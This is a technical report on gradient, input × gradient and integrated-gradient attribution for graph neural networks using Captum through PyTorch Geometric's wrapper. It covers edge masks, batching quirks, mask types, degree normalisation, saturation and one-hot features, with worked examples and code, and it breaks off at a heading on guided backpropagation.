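# Gradient and integrated-gradient attribution for graph neural networks with Captum, and how it fails

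## Graph neural networks and the attribution question

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that takes a graph as its input. A graph is a set of nodes and the edges that connect pairs of them, such as atoms and chemical bonds, papers and citations, or the accounts of a social network and the links between them. Some GNNs predict a property of a single node, such as the topic of a paper. Others predict a property of the whole graph, such as whether a molecule is active against a given protein. The output is one or a few numbers, and you can't tell from them which parts of the graph produced the prediction. Feature attribution methods try to show this by scoring how much each input of a trained model contributed to one prediction.

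PyTorch Geometric (PyG) is an open-source library for building and training GNNs in PyTorch, a general deep-learning framework. *PyG 2.0* (Fey, Sunil and colleagues, 2025) describes the library's current design. Captum is a PyTorch library of attribution methods, and *Captum* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2020) presents it as applicable to any PyTorch model. PyG includes a wrapper that connects it to Captum.

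### A molecule as a graph

In a molecular graph, each atom is a node and each bond is an edge. Every node has a feature vector, which usually includes the atom's element as a one-hot code. This code has one position per element, with a 1 for the atom's own element and 0 elsewhere. With the elements in the order H, C, N, O, F, carbon is (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) and nitrogen is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0). *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2017) used this five-element code on a dataset of about 134,000 small organic molecules, along with other features, including the atomic number, whether the atom belongs to an aromatic system, and how many hydrogens it has.

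A molecular graph can represent hydrogens as separate nodes or as a count on the heavier atom they are bonded to. Gilmer and colleagues tried both, and using separate nodes gave graphs of up to 29 nodes and slowed training roughly tenfold. If a prediction depends on a hydrogen, an attribution method can credit that hydrogen's node in the first encoding, but only a feature of the neighbouring atom in the second.

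The vectors can also be long. *WOMBAT* (Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for explanations of molecular GNNs, uses 100 positions for the atomic number and another 100 for the hydrogen count, so each atom has 200 features, of which exactly two are 1.

Edges can have features too, typically a one-hot code for single, double, triple or aromatic bonds. Because each message travels in one direction, Gilmer and colleagues replaced each undirected bond with two directed edges that carry the same label. PyG stores edges as a list of pairs of node numbers. Under this convention, a chain of three atoms has two bonds and four entries in the list: 0→1, 1→0, 1→2 and 2→1.

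### Message passing and readout

One layer of a GNN performs message passing: neighbours send vectors along edges, and the receiving node combines them. Write $h_v^{(t)}$ for the vector of node $v$ after $t$ layers, starting from its input features, $h_v^{(0)} = x_v$. Then

$$h_v^{(t+1)} = U\left(h_v^{(t)},\ \bigoplus_{w \in N(v)} M\left(h_v^{(t)}, h_w^{(t)}, e_{wv}\right)\right)$$

where $N(v)$ is the set of neighbours of $v$ and $e_{wv}$ holds the features of the edge from $w$ to $v$. The function $M$ computes the message that $w$ sends to $v$. The symbol $\bigoplus$ stands for an aggregation such as a sum, a mean or a maximum, whose result does not depend on the order of the messages, since a node has no "first" neighbour. The function $U$ turns the node's old vector and the aggregated messages into a new vector. Both $M$ and $U$ are differentiable, and training normally sets their weights.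 Gilmer and colleagues showed that at least eight earlier models fit a version of this scheme with a sum as the aggregation; the form with a free choice of aggregation is the one in PyG's *Creating Message Passing Networks*, a tutorial in the library's documentation.

The tutorial's main example is the graph convolutional network (GCN) layer. It multiplies each neighbour's vector by a weight matrix, divides the result by $\sqrt{\deg(v)}\sqrt{\deg(w)}$, where $\deg$ is a node's number of edges, then sums the results and adds a constant bias. A neighbour with many edges contributes less than an otherwise identical neighbour with few. The layer also gives every node an edge to itself so that the update includes the node's own features. These self-loops don't correspond to bonds.

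Each layer carries information one step along the graph, so after $T$ layers a node's vector can depend only on nodes up to $T$ steps away. The number of layers has to match the structure that the model must recognise. For example, the models in WOMBAT detect small groups of atoms, and the largest model needs seven layers.

For a node-level task the prediction comes from the final vector of the target node. A graph-level task needs one more step, the readout, which turns all the node vectors into one prediction for the whole graph:

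$$\hat{y} = R\left(\{h_v^{(T)} : v \in G\}\right)$$

The readout $R$, like the aggregation inside a layer, must give the same result for any ordering of the nodes, and sums, means and maxima are again common choices. In a node-level task with three message-passing layers, an atom four bonds from the target cannot affect the prediction, so any non-zero attribution score for it would be an error. In a graph-level task, the readout combines all the nodes, so any atom in the molecule may affect the prediction.

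### Logits, probabilities and gradients

A classifier's last layer produces one raw score for each class, the logit. A logit can be any real number. The softmax function converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}}$$

Attributing a class's probability can give different results from attributing its logit, because the probability also depends on the logits of all the other classes. Suppose a model gives "toxic" a logit of 3 and "harmless" a logit of 1, so that the probability of "toxic" is about 0.88. If a change to the molecule lowers the "harmless" logit to 0 and leaves the "toxic" logit at 3, the probability of "toxic" rises to about 0.95. An input that affects only the "harmless" logit would therefore receive attribution for the probability of "toxic" but none for its logit. In PyG, the user declares whether the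 model returns raw values, probabilities or log-probabilities, as described in *Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, the documentation page for its explanation tools.

The gradient is the basic tool of the methods considered here. The partial derivative $\partial F / \partial x_i$ is the rate at which an output $F$ changes when an input $x_i$ changes slightly and everything else stays fixed. If it equals 3, raising $x_i$ by 0.01 raises $F$ by about 0.03. Training a network already requires such derivatives with respect to its weights, and the same backward pass yields them for the inputs with little extra computation.

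The appeal of gradients comes from linear models. In $F = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n$, the derivative with respect to $x_i$ is the constant coefficient $w_i$, and $w_ix_i$ is exactly what that input adds to the total. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call the gradient the natural analogue of those coefficients for a deep network. The analogy holds only locally, because a network's gradient varies with the input and its value at one point does not determine the effect of a large change. With one-hot features, a small step also makes little chemical sense, because an atom cannot be slightly more nitrogen than another.

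### What an attribution answers

Sundararajan and colleagues define an attribution for a function $F$ with $n$ inputs, at an input $x$ and relative to a baseline $x'$ (a reference input that stands for the absence of information), as a vector $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$ in which $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to the prediction $F(x)$. This definition depends mostly on the word "contribution", which it leaves undefined. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) say there are many competing methods because there is no consensus on what "attribution" means.

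Part of the disagreement is about which change to measure. Kokhlikyan and colleagues divide attribution functions into local ones, which describe how the output responds to a slight perturbation of the input, and global ones, which describe the effect of an input relative to a chosen baseline. The term "global" is slightly misleading, because both kinds explain a single prediction. The two can give completely different attributions for the same input even when both are calculated correctly.

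*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes feature attribution, which scores parts of the input, from data attribution, which scores training examples, and component attribution, which scores parts of the model such as neurons. This report covers only feature attribution.

Even feature attribution covers more than one question on a graph. Suppose a model detects an NH₂ group attached to a carbon atom. A chemist might ask which node mattered, and "this nitrogen" would be a reasonable answer. She might also ask whether the nitrogen's element, its hydrogen count, or both mattered. If she asks which edge mattered, the answer is the bond between the carbon and the nitrogen. A ranking of atoms can't establish this, because a molecule may contain both atoms without a bond between them.

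For a graph with $N$ nodes and $D$ features per node, an attribution method returns an $N \times D$ table of feature scores and, separately, one score per edge. A molecule of 20 atoms and 21 bonds, in the 200-feature encoding of WOMBAT, gets 4,000 feature scores and 42 edge scores, two per bond. The method doesn't score atoms directly, so somebody has to decide how to combine the 200 feature scores in each atom's row.

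Edges also pose a difficulty, because an entry such as "0→1" in an edge list is a pair of labels, and a derivative with respect to a label has no meaning. PyG works around this with an edge mask, which multiplies the message sent along each edge by a number, 1 for present and 0 for absent. Fey and colleagues write that the wrapper for Captum starts every mask value at 1, which leaves the prediction unchanged, and applies the mask to the messages in every layer. Because the mask is a continuous input, the output has a derivative with respect to each edge's mask value.

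### Faithful to the model, or true about the world

Suppose a model predicts that a compound is mutagenic, and the attribution highlights a carbon ring instead of the nitro group a chemist would expect. The attribution may be wrong, or it may correctly show that the model relies on rings because rings and mutagenicity happened to occur together in the training data. Matuszek and colleagues start from the problem that an unexpected attribution alone cannot show whether the explanation method failed or the model learned a shortcut.

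*AttributionLab* (2023) points out that even a model with 100% accuracy on a dataset may not have learned the rule that generated the labels, because several rules can fit the same data.

Faithfulness is the degree to which attributions reflect what the model computes, regardless of what a human expects. The usual reference is *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which is about language models, but its distinction between faithfulness and plausibility also applies to graph neural networks. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but false account of how the model reached it.

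Two of their recommendations apply directly to molecules. A test of faithfulness should not rely on human judgement of an explanation's quality, since people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. It should also not rely on human labels of what the model ought to have used, because an explanation has to account for wrong predictions as well as right ones. A chemist's annotation of the "correct" atoms is such a label, unless there is independent evidence that the model uses those atoms.

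Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies the computation it describes, so some input will always expose a mismatch, and a single counterexample shows little about how useful a method is in practice. But *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still calls validating faithfulness an open problem, because researchers can assess it only through proxies that rest on different assumptions.

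An attribution that looks wrong is worth investigating, because it may accurately reflect a weakness in the model. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a published GNN for drug screening and found that several atoms in one molecule had identical scores, although they were bonded to different neighbours. They traced this to the network's architecture, which did not fully mix atom and bond information, so atoms of the same element with the same number of bonds of each type contributed identically.

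Sometimes the user wants to learn about chemistry and the model is only a means to that. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that which of the two an attribution should be true to depends on the application, using credit risk and biological discovery as their two cases. The difference shows up with correlated features. If a model uses feature A and ignores feature B, an attribution that is true to the model gives B nothing, while one that is true to the data may give B a share because B carries the same information. PyG has a setting for a related choice, with "model" for explaining a GNN's prediction and "phenomenon" for explaining what underlies the dataset. A gradient depends only on the trained function and the input, so it can only establish facts about the model, and drawing conclusions about chemistry from them requires separate evidence.

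### A model small enough to check by hand

Consider a target node with the feature $x_0 = 0.5$ and two neighbours with the features $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 1$. An edge runs from each neighbour to the target, with edge masks $m_1 = 1$ and $m_2 = 1$. One message-passing layer adds up the target's own feature and the two masked messages:

$$s = x_0 + m_1x_1 + m_2x_2$$

The target's own term has no mask. The task is at node level, so there is no readout, and the output is

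$$F = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - s)$$

where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is $z$ for positive $z$ and 0 otherwise. Sundararajan and colleagues use this function with a single input; here the input is a sum over a small graph. $F$ equals $s$ as long as $s$ is below 1, and it stays at 1 once $s$ reaches 1, a flat stretch known as saturation.

With the values above, $s = 0.5 + 1 + 1 = 2.5$ and $F = 1$. Setting both masks to 0 leaves only the target node's contribution, so $s = 0.5$ and $F = 0.5$. Restoring either edge raises $s$ to 1.5 and $F$ to 1, and restoring the other as well does not change $F$. Each node has a single feature, so "which node" and "which feature" have the same answer here, but "which edge" is a separate question. The candidates for credit are $x_0$, $x_1$, $x_2$, $m_1$ and $m_2$. Together they bring $s$ well past the point where $F$ stops rising, so a method has to divide credit for an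 output of 1 among inputs that supply more than is needed to produce it.

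## How a graph model is passed to Captum

PyG and Captum use the first dimension of a tensor for different things. In Captum, dimension 0 counts independent examples, so a tensor of shape 32 × 3 × 224 × 224 is a batch of 32 images. Captum's source code for integrated gradients documents this assumption for every input. In PyG, dimension 0 of the feature table counts nodes, so a molecule of 20 atoms with 200 features each is a 20 × 200 tensor. Message passing mixes the rows, so they are not independent, and the whole table is one example.

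The mismatch matters most for integrated gradients (IG). IG takes the gradient at a series of points between a baseline and the input, averages these gradients, and multiplies the average by the difference between the input and the baseline. Captum uses 50 points by default. Unless the user limits the batch size, it stacks all 50 versions of the input along dimension 0 and runs them through the model as one batch. It also makes 50 copies of any other tensor the model needs and stacks them along the same dimension.

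This works well for images, but for the molecule the stacked feature table has 1,000 rows, and the edge list, which should have two rows and 42 columns, grows to 100 rows. PyG's layers then raise an error because their base class, defined in PyG's *Source code for torch_geometric.nn.conv.message_passing*, accepts only edge lists with two rows.

A user can avoid this error by defining the edge list inside the forward function, where Captum can't repeat it, but the result is worse. The model receives 1,000 atoms while the edges connect only atoms 0 to 19, so the other 49 copies of the molecule have no bonds. In a node-level task, Captum returns scores for this input without a warning.

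### One graph as a batch of one

PyG's solution is to present the graph as a batch that contains one example. The code is in PyG's *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.algorithm.captum*. A function called `to_captum_input` adds a leading dimension of 1, so the 20 × 200 table becomes 1 × 20 × 200. It also separates the tensors that Captum should score from those that the model needs but Captum should leave alone. A class called `CaptumModel` then wraps the GNN, and on every forward pass it does the following:

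1. It checks that dimension 0 equals 1, and otherwise stops with the message "Dimension 0 of input should be 1".
2. It removes the extra dimension and, if the run scores edges, attaches the edge mask to the model's layers.
3. It runs the GNN.
4. It detaches the mask and selects the output to explain.

Fifty stacked steps would fail the first check. `CaptumExplainer`, the class that users normally work with, therefore sets Captum's `internal_batch_size` to 1, which makes the IG steps run one after another. According to PyG's *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.algorithm.captum_explainer*, it overrides any other value and prints a warning. This is slower, since 50 steps take 50 separate forward and backward passes. Saliency is unaffected because it needs only one gradient.

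People who call Captum on a `CaptumModel` without using `CaptumExplainer` must set `internal_batch_size=1`, or they get the error about dimension 0. Stacking several graphs along dimension 0 causes the same error. PyG's batching avoids it by joining the graphs, with no edges between them, into one large graph that still has a single table of nodes. It also adds a vector, `batch`, with each node's graph number. Debian's *File: test_captum_explainer.py*, a packaged copy of the tests in PyG 2.7.0, includes calls that use this batching, with four nodes split between two graphs.

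### Node features, edges or both

The wrapper has three mask types, which determine what Captum scores. With each type, Captum scores the following for the molecule with 20 atoms and 21 bonds.

| Mask type | Inputs that Captum scores | Inputs without a score | Shape of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `node` | node features | edge list, extra arguments | 20 × 200 |
| `edge` | edge mask | node features, edge list, extra arguments | 42 |
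| `node_and_edge` | node features and edge mask | edge list, extra arguments | 20 × 200 and 42 |

`to_captum_input` creates the edge mask, with one entry for each column of the edge list. Users set `node_mask_type` and `edge_mask_type`, and `CaptumExplainer` infers the mask type from them. For nodes, it accepts only `'attributes'`, which means one score for each feature of each node, and rejects `'object'`, which would mean one score per node.

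Edge features, such as the code for a single or double bond, are among the extra arguments and get no scores under any mask type. An edge score covers the whole message sent along a bond, so it can't show whether the bond's type mattered.

With IG, the mask type also changes the size of the scores. IG scores should add up to the model's output at the input minus its output at the baseline. Captum's default baseline is zero, and in the three-node example from the previous section the output at the input is $F = 1$. A `node` run starts with all features at 0, where $F = 0$, so its scores total 1. An `edge` run keeps the features and starts with both mask values at 0, where $F = 0.5$, so its scores total 0.5. A `node_and_edge` run starts with everything at 0, so its scores also total 1, but this total is split between the features and the edges. Edge scores from a joint run are therefore not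 comparable with those from an edge-only run.

### What the mask does inside a layer

The function `set_masks`, in Debian's *File: utils.py* from PyG 2.6.1, attaches the mask to the model's message-passing layers, except those where the user has set `explain` to `False`. The layers share one mask, so each edge gets a single score for its use in all of them. Layers that don't inherit from PyG's `MessagePassing` class get no mask, so the scores don't include any influence an edge has through them.

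Some layers have a faster routine that computes and aggregates the messages in one step. PyG turns this routine off during an explanation because it leaves no separate messages for the mask to multiply.

A GCN layer adds a self-loop to each of the molecule's 20 nodes, which makes 62 messages, but the mask has only 42 entries. When the two numbers differ, PyG appends a fixed 1 to the mask for every node, so a node's message to itself always passes at full strength and never receives an edge score. If the user's graph already contains some self-loops, PyG drops their entries from the mask at this point, and those edges score zero.

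Degree normalisation causes a larger discrepancy. PyG computes the degrees in the GCN formula from the edge list and edge weights before it applies the explanation mask, so the mask does not change the degrees. Setting an edge's mask to 0 is therefore not the same as deleting the edge.

The three-node graph can show the size of the difference. Suppose its layer is a GCN layer with a weight of 1 and no bias. Counting incoming edges and self-loops, the target has degree 3 and each neighbour has degree 1. The target's new value is

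$$\frac{0.5}{3} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}} \approx 1.32$$

With the second edge masked, the last term disappears and the value falls to about 0.74. With the second edge deleted, the target's degree also falls to 2, and the value is $0.5/2 + 1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.96$. The mask makes the loss of this edge look more than one and a half times as large as deletion does. (IG also uses mask values between 0 and 1, which correspond to no real graph.)

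### Graphs with several node types

A heterogeneous graph has more than one type of node or edge, such as users and movies connected by ratings. PyG keeps a separate feature table for each node type and a separate edge list for each edge type. For these graphs, `to_captum_input` produces one tensor per node type and one mask per edge type, and a second wrapper, `CaptumHeteroModel`, converts them back into the form the model expects. The attributions are also separated by node and edge type. Debian's *File: captum_explainer_hetero_link.py*, an official PyG example, applies IG this way to a model that predicts movie ratings.

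The edge scores from this second wrapper need checking. PyG's mask functions can pass each mask value $m$ through a sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-m})$, which is useful for explanation methods that learn unbounded mask values. `CaptumModel` switches the sigmoid off. `CaptumHeteroModel` calls `set_hetero_masks` without switching it off, and in PyG 2.6.1 that function applies the sigmoid by default. Judging from the two files, a mask value of 1 would multiply a message by about 0.73 and a mask value of 0 would multiply it by 0.5, so the edges would be weakened at the input and only half removed at the baseline.

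In the three-node example, suppose the neighbours are of a different type from the target. The sum $s$ would then rise from $0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5$ at the baseline to about $0.5 + 0.73 + 0.73 = 1.96$ at the input. Since $F$ stays at 1 over this range, both edges would score 0, although the correct total for an edge-only run is 0.5.

PyG's tests would not reveal such an error, because for heterogeneous graphs they check only that the explanation has a valid form. To test for it, a user can run the wrapped model with all mask values set to 1 and compare its output with the original model's. The problem does not affect runs that score only node features, because they set no edge mask.

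### Supported methods

`CaptumExplainer` accepts six of Captum's methods:

- `Saliency` returns the gradient, by default as an absolute value.
- `InputXGradient` multiplies the gradient by the input.
- `IntegratedGradients` is IG.
- `Deconvolution` and `GuidedBackprop` change how gradients pass backwards through ReLU functions.
- `ShapleyValueSampling` uses no gradients. It adds inputs in random orders and averages the change in the output that each one causes.

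Kokhlikyan and colleagues divide Captum's algorithms into primary, neuron and layer attribution. All six are primary methods, which attribute the output to the model's inputs. PyG's wrapper doesn't cover the other two groups, which deal with hidden neurons.

`CaptumExplainer` rejects any method whose `attribute` function has a `baselines` argument with no default value. This rules out `GradientShap` and `DeepLiftShap`, which, according to Captum's README, compare the input with a distribution of baselines. IG is accepted because Captum uses zero when the user gives no baseline.

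The source code doesn't explain the rule. It probably exists because the wrapper creates the edge mask itself, so users would have to supply baselines that match a tensor they never see. The rule currently has no effect, because a method must also be on the list of six. The tests confirm that PyG also rejects `FeatureAblation`, `Occlusion`, `DeepLift`, `KernelShap` and `Lime`.

### Selecting the output

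A node classifier returns a table with one row per node and one column per class, and the gradient is computed for a single entry. The argument `index` selects the row and `target` selects the column. Each row represents a graph in the batch for graph-level tasks, or a candidate edge for link prediction. For regression, the wrapper sets `target` to `None` because there are no classes. In PyG's examples of explaining a model, the caller gives no target, and PyG explains the class the model predicted.

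According to PyG's reference page *torch_geometric.explain.algorithm.CaptumExplainer*, `index` can also be a tensor of several indices. Captum then computes the gradients of all the selected outputs in one PyTorch call, which adds them up, so `index=torch.tensor([1, 3])` gives one table of scores for the sum of the two outputs. With saliency, a feature that raises one output and lowers the other by the same amount gets a score of zero, which hides its effect. To get separate explanations for two nodes, the user has to call the explainer twice.

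Binary classifiers often return one number per node or graph. `CaptumModel` converts that number $p$ into two columns, $1 - p$ and $p$, so that `target` can be 0 or 1. This makes sense only if $p$ is a probability, since one minus a logit is not the score of the other class. The wrapper therefore requires `return_type='probs'` for binary tasks, so the attribution scores explain a probability. A user who wants to explain a logit can declare the task as regression, because the wrapper then leaves the single output unchanged.

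PyG doesn't convert the model's output to match this setting, and a note in the source code lists checking the output type as work still to do. If a binary model returns logits and the user declares probabilities, the call still runs, but it explains $1 - z$ whenever the predicted class is 0.

### A call with integrated gradients

The example below explains the predicted class of one molecule. It sets the baseline explicitly and uses 200 steps instead of the default 50. The model's forward function takes `x`, `edge_index` and `batch`, in that order, and returns logits.

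```python
import torch
from torch_geometric.explain import CaptumExplainer, Explainer

# Baseline for the node features, with the extra leading dimension:
x_base = torch.zeros(1, 20, 200)

explainer = Explainer(
    model=model.eval(),
    algorithm=CaptumExplainer(
        'IntegratedGradients',
        baselines=(x_base, 0.0),    # node features, edge mask
        n_steps=200,
    ),
    explanation_type='model',
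    node_mask_type='attributes',    # both masks are set, so the
    edge_mask_type='object',        # mask type is node_and_edge
    model_config=dict(
        mode='multiclass_classification',
        task_level='graph',
        return_type='raw',          # the model returns logits
    ),
)

batch = torch.zeros(20, dtype=torch.long)    # all atoms in graph 0
explanation = explainer(data.x, data.edge_index, batch=batch)

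explanation.node_mask    # shape [20, 200]
explanation.edge_mask    # shape [42]
```

`CaptumExplainer` passes `baselines` and `n_steps` to Captum. With two inputs, the baselines must be a tuple in the same order as the inputs. Each entry can be a tensor of matching shape or a single number, which Captum uses for every position. The user sets the baseline when creating the explainer, before it receives a graph. A single number works for any graph, but a tensor made for a molecule of 20 atoms won't fit one of 25.

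The order of extra arguments also matters, because `CaptumExplainer` discards their names and passes the values to the model by position. If a model expects `edge_attr` before `batch` and the user writes `batch=..., edge_attr=...`, the model receives the `batch` value as `edge_attr` and the `edge_attr` value as `batch`.

IG in Captum can also return a convergence delta, which is the gap between the computed sum of the scores and the sum that they should have. Captum recommends a larger `n_steps` when this gap is large. `CaptumExplainer` cannot return it, because the code that unpacks Captum's result expects only the scores and fails if a second value comes with them. To get the delta, the user has to call Captum directly:

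```python
from captum.attr import IntegratedGradients
from torch_geometric.explain.algorithm.captum import (
    CaptumModel, to_captum_input)

inputs, extra = to_captum_input(
    data.x, data.edge_index, 'node_and_edge', batch)
ig = IntegratedGradients(CaptumModel(model, 'node_and_edge'))

scores, delta = ig.attribute(
    inputs,
    baselines=(x_base, 0.0),
    target=1,                       # class to explain
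    additional_forward_args=extra,
    n_steps=200,
    internal_batch_size=1,          # required for graphs
    return_convergence_delta=True,
)
```

Here the scores keep their leading dimension of 1, and the user chooses the class.

The current release of PyG is 2.8. Its release notes list support for PyTorch 2.9 to 2.12 and mention no change to `CaptumExplainer`. Captum's latest release, 0.9.0, dropped the visualisation tool Captum Insights, according to *Update Captum tutorial dependencies for Captum 0.8.0*, a proposed change to the PyTorch tutorials. Captum's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch* lists Python 3.10 and PyTorch 2.3 as the minimum versions, so Captum's requirements are compatible with those of PyG 2.8. PyG warns that its explanation interface may still change.

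### Inputs that never reach the output

Several kinds of failure all produce the PyTorch error that one of the differentiated tensors "appears to not have been used in the graph". The "graph" here is PyTorch's record of the computation, not the molecule or network under study. The error means PyTorch found no path from the output back to an input that Captum is scoring.

One cause of the error is a model with too few layers for its graph. In an ordinary graph, all the nodes share one feature table, so a node too far from the target gets a row of zero gradients without an error. In a heterogeneous graph, each node type has its own table. If no node of some type can reach the target within the available layers, PyTorch never uses that table and returns no gradient for it. Adding layers can remove the error but also changes the model, so it is better to leave that node type out of the attribution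 and record its scores as zero.

The code of `set_masks` suggests that the error could also occur after another explanation method, such as GNNExplainer, has run on the same model. If that method registered its learned edge mask as a trainable parameter of each layer, PyTorch keeps the parameter's name even after PyG clears the mask, and `set_masks` then converts every new mask into a parameter. The conversion creates a new tensor that is not connected to the mask Captum supplied, so no gradient would reach that mask. Copying the model before the other method runs, and giving the copy to Captum, avoids the risk.

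The same error occurs outside PyG. A user of the Deep Graph Library (DGL), another GNN library, tries to score edges with IG in the DGL forum thread *Captum Explainability for Heterogeneous Graphs Edges*. The user wrote a forward function by hand, without a PyG-style wrapper, passed the edge mask to the model as an edge weight, and set `internal_batch_size` to the number of edges. Captum counts each edge as an example, so a batch of that size holds exactly one IG step, which is also the purpose of PyG's leading dimension.

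The script stops with the error about an unused tensor, and the thread closed without a solution. The model has one layer and reads its output from a single node type, while the script tries to compute scores for every edge type in turn. Edges that end at other node types can't affect that output, which is probably why PyTorch found no gradient. One reply suggested converting the graph to a homogeneous one. That would fit this explanation, since all the edges would then share one mask, and those that don't affect the output would get a gradient of zero.

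## How plain gradients score nodes and features

Saliency, input × gradient, guided backpropagation and deconvolution all use the gradient at a single point, which is the graph as the model received it. Each takes one forward pass and one backward pass, and none needs a baseline.

### Saliency and input × gradient

Captum runs the model, selects the output $F$ to explain, and has PyTorch compute the derivative of $F$ with respect to every entry of the feature table. For feature $j$ of node $v$, the first two methods then return

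$$\text{saliency: } \left|\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_{vj}}\right| \qquad\qquad \text{input} \times \text{gradient: } x_{vj}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_{vj}}$$

Captum takes the absolute value of the gradient by default, so the score doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the output. Setting `abs=False` keeps the sign. PyG users can write `CaptumExplainer('Saliency', abs=False)`, because PyG passes the argument on to Captum.

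Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions*, a page of the library's documentation, explains saliency as a first-order Taylor expansion. Near the input, a linear function stands in for the network:

$$F(x+\delta) \approx F(x) + \sum_{v,j} \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_{vj}}\,\delta_{vj}$$

Saliency reports the size of each coefficient in this function. Input × gradient reports the coefficient times the feature's value.

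If we lower both neighbours' features from 1 to 0.1 in the three-node example, then $s = 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.7$, which is below the flat stretch, so $F = 0.7$. Saliency is 1 for all three nodes, because a small increase in any node's feature raises $F$ by the same amount. Input × gradient is 0.5 for the target and 0.1 for each neighbour, which add up to $F$. Occlusion, which sets one feature at a time to zero and records the drop in $F$, gives the same three scores as input × gradient. He and Mishne (2025), in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, point out that input × gradient, integrated gradients and occlusion always agree for a GNN with one linear layer. They can differ when the model is non-linear.

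Saliency also depends on a feature's units. Suppose a model takes the atomic number as a single feature (7 for nitrogen). Dividing that feature by 10 and multiplying its weight by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged but makes its saliency ten times as large. Input × gradient stays the same.

### Scores for elements the atom does not have

With one-hot features the two methods can disagree about what matters in a single atom. Take a nitrogen atom and suppose the backward pass gives the gradients in the second row:

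| | H | C | N | O | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature value | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | −0.4 |
| Saliency | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Input × gradient | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

Saliency is highest for oxygen, although the atom is nitrogen. The score correctly gives the rate at which $F$ would rise if the oxygen position increased slightly while the nitrogen position stayed at 1, but no molecule contains such an atom. Input × gradient gives every absent element a score of zero. In the WOMBAT encoding, where two of an atom's 200 features are 1, input × gradient gives at most two non-zero scores per atom, while saliency can give 200.

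The gradients of absent elements are still useful if the user keeps their signs. Replacing nitrogen with oxygen lowers the nitrogen position by 1 and raises the oxygen position by 1, so the Taylor expansion estimates the effect as $0.9 - 0.6 = 0.3$. For fluorine the estimate is $-0.4 - 0.6 = -1.0$. With absolute values, the same subtraction for fluorine wrongly gives $-0.2$. Even the signed estimate is rough for a non-linear model, because swapping an element is a large change.

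The nitrogen's score of 0.6 can change even when the model's output stays the same for every possible element. If $F$ is linear in this atom's element code, with the five gradients as its weights and a constant bias, we can subtract 0.6 from all five weights and add 0.6 to the bias. Exactly one position in the code is always 1, so $F$ doesn't change for any element the atom could be. But the gradients become −0.8, −0.5, 0, 0.3 and −1.0, and the nitrogen scores zero under both methods. The estimate for replacing nitrogen with oxygen is still 0.3. Sundararajan and colleagues count it as a strength of gradients that two networks with equal outputs for all inputs have equal gradients. That guarantee doesn't apply here, because these two models agree on valid one-hot codes but differ on some other inputs, such as a vector of zeros.

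Input × gradient always gives a score of 0 to a feature whose value is 0. If a prediction depends on an atom *not* being aromatic, and the encoding marks this with a 0, the method can't show this. A one-hot code avoids the problem by giving each value its own position. In WOMBAT, "no hydrogens" is a position that can be 1, so it can get a nonzero score.

### Saturation

With the original values of the three-node example, $s = 2.5$ and $F = 1$. By the chain rule,

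$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_0} = F'(s), \qquad \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_1} = F'(s)\,m_1, \qquad \frac{\partial F}{\partial m_1} = F'(s)\,x_1$$

and the second neighbour's derivatives have the same form. The slope $F'(s)$ is 1 when $s$ is below 1 and 0 when $s$ is above 1. At $s = 2.5$ it is 0, so all five gradients are 0, and multiplying them by the inputs changes nothing. Yet $F$ is a function of all five inputs, and it falls from 1 to 0 if all the features are set to zero.

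With both neighbours present, zero is arguably a fair score for the first, since removing it alone leaves $s$ at 1.5 and $F$ at 1. Occlusion would also give it zero. If we delete the second neighbour from the graph, $s$ is 1.5 and the gradient is still 0, but removing the first neighbour would now cut $F$ from 1 to 0.5. Plain gradients therefore violate sensitivity, the requirement by Sundararajan and colleagues that a feature get a non-zero score if changing it alone, from its baseline value to its actual value, changes the prediction. Integrated gradients satisfies sensitivity by also taking gradients at points below the flat stretch.

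A row of zeros is easy to notice, but in a trained GNN with thousands of ReLUs, only some are inactive. The inactive ones block the gradient through themselves but not through the others, so the scores look normal while leaving out part of the model. He and Mishne point out that if an edge's signal passes through inactive neurons, you cannot tell from its gradient what the edge would do if those neurons were active.

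A readout that takes a maximum has a similar effect, because only the atom with the largest value at each position of the final node vectors receives a gradient there. If a molecule contains two groups that each trigger the prediction and one has a slightly higher value, the other gets no credit through that position, even though it would supply the maximum if the first were removed.

Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Decision Gradients*, show saturation in trained image classifiers. They brighten an image step by step from black and track the logit. In one example, the logit climbs from 0 to 7.2 in the first fifth of the steps. They judge that gradients give better explanations where the logit climbs steeply than where it is flat, and the complete image often lies in a flat stretch. They base this judgement partly on how the gradient maps look, and they did not test graphs.

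It is less clear how often saturation spoils a GNN explanation. He and Mishne report from earlier comparisons that saliency is consistently a strong competitor and often beats more sophisticated methods. But a method that does well on average can still explain a single prediction badly. If the scores are all close to zero, it is worth removing several inputs together to see whether the prediction changes.

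### Guided backpropagation and deconvolution

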